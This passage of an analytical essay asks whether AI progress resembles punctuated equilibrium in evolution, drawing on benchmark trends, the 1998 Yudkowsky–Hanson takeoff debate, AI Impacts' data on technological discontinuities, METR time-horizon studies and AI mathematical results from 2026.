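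It did not follow a period of stasis either. The closest thing to a pause was GPT-4's lead. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record, almost a year later, was only 126.5. According to Epoch AI, no model since has led for nearly as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

But the record barely moved in 2023 because one model was far ahead and the others were catching up. The best model with downloadable weights scored 109.7 in February, and by December another had reached 118, so AI systems were still improving.

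In punctuated equilibrium, a burst of change should also end. In Epoch AI's data, the records from September 2024 to June 2026 stay close to a single straight line, with no return to the earlier pace. Two years is too short to rule out a later slowdown, but so far the data show one lasting change of speed. The sharpness of that change is uncertain, because several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the scores well on each measure. The speed-up may also be limited to some parts of AI. The three measures that show it rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models by trial and error. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, showed no speed-up, although it has little data from before the reasoning models.

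### Bursts of new architectures

In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) counted neural network architectures instead of scores. The catalogue has 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024, with peaks of 16 in 2017, the year of the transformer, and 19 in 2021, when new image models spread. Spiro describes the years between as relative stasis, but the other eleven years averaged about eight new architectures each.

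Spiro measures unevenness as the standard deviation of the yearly counts divided by their average. The result is 0.53 for AI, 0.79 for Cambrian trilobites and 2.19 for mammals after the extinction of the dinosaurs. The AI figure is lower than the other two, but Spiro states that it lies between them and is therefore consistent with punctuated equilibrium.

Some unevenness would occur by chance. With 125 architectures over 13 years, the average is 9.6 a year, and random counts with that average would have a variation of about 0.32 (one divided by the square root of 9.6). The observed 0.53 is higher, so the rate of new designs probably did change over the period, but it may have changed smoothly. Spiro also fits the cumulative total almost perfectly with an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, steepens and levels off. Yearly counts taken from such a curve rise to a single broad peak and then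 fall. By a rough calculation, that rise and fall alone gives a variation of about 0.5, so almost none of the observed variation needs to come from bursts.

Most of Spiro's study examines a different resemblance, comparing the results of 935 experiments that removed or altered part of an AI system with the effects of mutations in living things. Removing a component made the system worse in 68% of cases and better in 13%, and the distribution of effects had a shape similar to that in fruit flies and yeast. Spiro concedes that any system built from modules might show this shape. Whatever its cause, the resemblance is in how much changes matter, not when they happen.

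A count of new architectures also cannot show stasis, because stasis means that a design changes little after it appears. The transformer might have stayed much the same since 2017 while researchers invented dozens of other architectures, or it might have changed steadily under the same name. Spiro comes closest to addressing this by following the transformer's descendants, and finds that altering a component has a narrower range of effects in later versions. That would fit a maturing design, but it does not measure how much the design has changed. To measure that, someone would have to record the same features in successive versions and run tests like the ones Hunt used on fossils.

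## Does punctuated equilibrium support a discontinuous AI takeoff?

Biology might give a reason to expect a sudden takeoff even if technology does not follow the fossil pattern. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of futurists. Yudkowsky had proposed a "seed AI", a program that could redesign itself. Hanson asked why such a program would find a long series of easy, large improvements when human progress had come mostly from many small ones.

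### Breakthroughs and bottlenecks

In a message titled *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) agreed with Hanson about the last 50,000 years of human evolution but wrote that on any longer scale punctuated equilibrium "seems to be the rule". His example was the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe. In his account, one breakthrough leads to several large gains, and slow refinement follows until the next breakthrough. He saw the same "breakthroughs and bottlenecks" in AI research, where a few big successes stood out among many failures. He expected a seed AI to develop the same way.

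In his reply, *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that such leaps were short only compared with a million years. He also thought that growth rates had jumped, not levels, since the number of Cro-Magnons did not grow a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky objected that population was the wrong measure, because evolution had sharply raised intelligence before population and culture grew. That is a fair objection to Hanson's example, but it does not show that intelligence rose quickly on a human timescale.

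They also disagreed about whether a few insights account for most of AI's past progress. Hanson argued that if half a dozen did, anyone who read them on a single page would be nearly as good as an expert. Yudkowsky answered that general relativity fits into two sentences and still takes years to understand. But a student spends those years learning many smaller results, which is closer to Hanson's view that progress comes from many small insights.

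Later that month, Hanson wrote that what mattered was how concentrated in time biological innovation had been. To measure this, biologists would need to know what share of innovation happens when species split and how quickly it happens then. They still do not know that share.

Curt Adams, another member of the list, accepted that most change happens at speciation but called punctuated equilibrium a poor model for Yudkowsky's purpose. Adams (1998) noted that new fish species have appeared very quickly in African lakes but are not fundamentally different from fish elsewhere. This is the most damaging objection in the exchange, because Eldredge and Gould measured eye lenses and shells rather than capability. A trilobite with 17 columns of lenses, for example, is not obviously more capable than one with 18.

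### Orr's model of adaptation

Yudkowsky also cited new work by the evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr. In Orr's model, a population starts away from the best form for its environment. Mutations change it by random amounts in random directions, and selection favours those that bring it closer. A mutation that widens a shell by 8 mm is a great improvement if the shell is 10 mm too narrow, but if the shell is only 1 mm too narrow, the mutation makes it 7 mm too wide. So large steps tend to come early and small ones later.

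The sizes of the successful steps roughly follow an exponential distribution. In such a distribution, steps more than three times the average size make up 5% of all steps but contribute about 20% of their combined size. *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation* (Orr, 1999) describes adaptation as often involving a modest number of factors with large effects and more with smaller ones. Yudkowsky liked the model because it explained bursts by the nature of the search, an explanation that might also apply to AI research.

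Hanson (1998), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, wrote that Orr's paper assumes the best form changes suddenly and then stays fixed. If the best form drifts about as fast as the population can follow, the large early steps disappear. Orr's model therefore cannot be evidence that evolution is punctuated. Yudkowsky replied that the fossils had already established the pattern and that Orr was explaining it. But he conceded that punctuated equilibrium was "not even necessarily relevant" to a seed AI, because most explanations of it involve barriers that do not affect deliberate design.

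Hanson then applied the model to AI, arguing that large wins should be rare because the main change in the environment of AI programs was better hardware, which arrived fairly steadily. He thought researchers had found most of the big ideas early. Yudkowsky agreed that this described the past but expected more big ideas. The transformer suggests he was right to expect more, although one big idea is not enough for a sudden takeoff.

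### Why feedback is a separate argument

Yudkowsky had given another reason in his first message. He expected sharp jumps "even if there are no big wins", because a self-improving AI involves positive feedback. Natural selection made humans more intelligent, but their intelligence did not make natural selection work faster. A seed AI improves itself, so gains in its intelligence can speed up further improvement.

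Yudkowsky wrote this as *y*′ = *P*(*y*), where the speed of progress, *y*′, depends on the level of ability already reached, *y*. He added that he would bet everything he owned against a real AI following that equation exactly. The equation does not specify how strong the feedback is. Suppose ability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year.

| Speed of progress | Ability after 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years |
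|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of ability | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Equal to ability | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Ability squared | 2 | 10 | 100 |

All three cases have positive feedback, but only the last is explosive, and even that curve has no jump. Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, replied that people had long lived with positive feedback, so it did not by itself imply a break with history. He was right that Yudkowsky needed to show the feedback would be unusually strong.

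Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) uses the first nuclear reactor, from 1942, to illustrate how feedback can cross a threshold. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. While *k* was below 1, the reaction levelled off each time the physicists pulled out the control rod a little. When they pulled it out another twelve inches, *k* reached 1.0006 and the reaction began to double every two minutes. They let it run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase.

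A small change in design can therefore turn a process that levels off into one that keeps growing. This changes the growth rate without a sudden jump in the number of neutrons at the threshold. The analogy with AI is inexact, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, because nobody can make the same software improvement twice.

There is now direct evidence about feedback in AI that does not depend on fossils. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. However, outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted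 most of the evidence that METR considered most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

### From apes to humans

In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution, without relying on stasis or speciation. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and still share most of their genes, yet humans can do far more. Yudkowsky guessed that one improvement had led to another. Modelling other minds might have helped our ancestors model their own, which might have helped them develop language, which then made cleverness more useful in politics. Steady selection could therefore produce what looks like a leap. He acknowledged that this was a single case, produced by a process very unlike human thought.

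The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that evolution selected for reproductive success, not for the ability to accumulate knowledge and build technology. An ape slightly better at teaching might have had no more offspring than its neighbours. Once the ability began to increase reproductive success, it improved quickly from a low base. But AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so he expects them to build many weaker versions first.

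Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, found this plausible but not fully convincing. Culture may have been nearly useless to animals until they could copy one another accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill is lost after ten attempts on average, but at 95% it lasts for twenty. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make culture much more valuable, even if selection favours culture throughout. Developers can also miss simple ideas for years, as many did when they dismissed neural networks after the book *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. They may also train AI on what is easy to measure and end up with different abilities from the ones they wanted.

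Quintin Pope, who also works on AI, argued in 2023 that culture removed a bottleneck in passing knowledge between generations. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but very little of it reaches their offspring through genes, and most of it dies with them. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated far faster than evolution had allowed. AI has no comparable store of wasted learning, because developers already train models on humanity's written knowledge. However, a language model does not normally retain what it works out during a task, and an efficient way to retain it might remove a smaller bottleneck.

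Christiano and Pope give good reasons not to expect AI to repeat the human leap. Their case is strongest for abilities that developers can measure and train directly, and weaker for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest tests, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. If some missing ability is holding judgment back, judgment could improve suddenly once developers find that ability.

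### Continuous does not mean slow

Much of the current debate is about acceleration. One planning assumption in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) is "approximate continuity", which means that general ability will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Because the assumption ties progress to inputs rather than to calendar time, it could still hold if AI systems multiplied the amount of research within a few months and ability rose just as quickly.

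Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) found that progress was somewhat faster than before but saw no very large jumps, despite much bigger training runs. By November 2026, Mowshowitz thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself repeatedly, less than a year away. That forecast extends an accelerating trend and does not require a discontinuity.

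### How often does technology jump?

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for level jumps in the history of technology. It chose inventions that might have caused a jump, collected data on related measures and extended each earlier trend. It then measured each advance in years of progress on that trend and subtracted the years since the previous data point. The group counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from a well-defined trend.

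Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. The 32% is at best an upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers looked where they expected jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* independently found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. In AI Impacts' data, large robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points but 14% of total progress on average. Neither of the AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition errors, had a jump of even ten years.

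Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a discontinuity in AI progress would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, whereas a punctuation in the fossil record is followed by stasis.

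Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice its power. In 1945, nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times its power. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. The likely cause was the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not the chain reaction. Grace (2015) makes the same distinction in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, which matters because Yudkowsky's reactor example is about the chain reaction.

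The atomic bomb was not clearly a discontinuity in the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it replaced, excluding development costs, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An invention can therefore be a huge discontinuity on one measure and perhaps no advance on another.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can exploit software flaws. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

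Seven months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but that threshold is a poor fit for such a young trend. To pass it, Mythos would have had to jump ahead by about eight times the progress in the entire trend. Models had been improving for a little over a year, and Mythos added roughly half as much progress again, which was a real but small level jump on that measure.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so spending may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the earlier trend given its larger size and the time since previous models, but that the renewed ability to build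 larger models was effectively a break. A jump that follows from a jump in inputs would not violate continuity under Google DeepMind's definition.

Gaps between public releases can also make AI progress look more sudden than it was, as wide gaps between fossil samples can for evolution. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. With METR's data on Anthropic's internal models included, the jump looks more like part of an acceleration.

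### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures an AI's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

In early 2026 this measure seemed to jump. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The new model was about six months ahead of schedule if horizons normally double every seven months, but less than three months ahead if they double every four. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been almost zero or much larger than the estimate.

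The measure can also create jumps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slightly better model can pass through most of that range at once, so its horizon may grow tenfold with little gain in ability. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but much harder.

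In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. METR's older estimate was seven months (*METR Time Horizons*), so annual growth has risen from about threefold to about tenfold. This change in rate is large and better established than any jump by a single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried several ways of handling uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

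As with the bomb, other measures give different results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task-length estimates based on benchmarks with data on actual work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times the task length OpenAI reported and 41 times the length Google reported.

### The mathematics of October 2026

In October 2026, AI companies published a burst of major mathematical results. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximate solutions, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving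 a standard logic problem takes exponential time.

A graph of results by publication date would show a leap that month, but it would exaggerate the leap, because OpenAI presumably did not find hundreds of results on the day it released them. Still, OpenAI's release schedule cannot explain the whole leap. Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core discovery to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. Models at two companies had evidently become able to produce the same result at about the same time.

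Even so, a burst of proofs can come from steady improvement, because a proof either works or does not. Aeroplanes steadily became faster and flew farther for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. In 1919 one crossed without stopping, about four times as fast as the best liners. AI may likewise have improved steadily at mathematics until many open problems became solvable at around the same time. To find out whether ability jumped, researchers could give the same problems to a series of older models with the same computing budget and see how close each one came to a proof.
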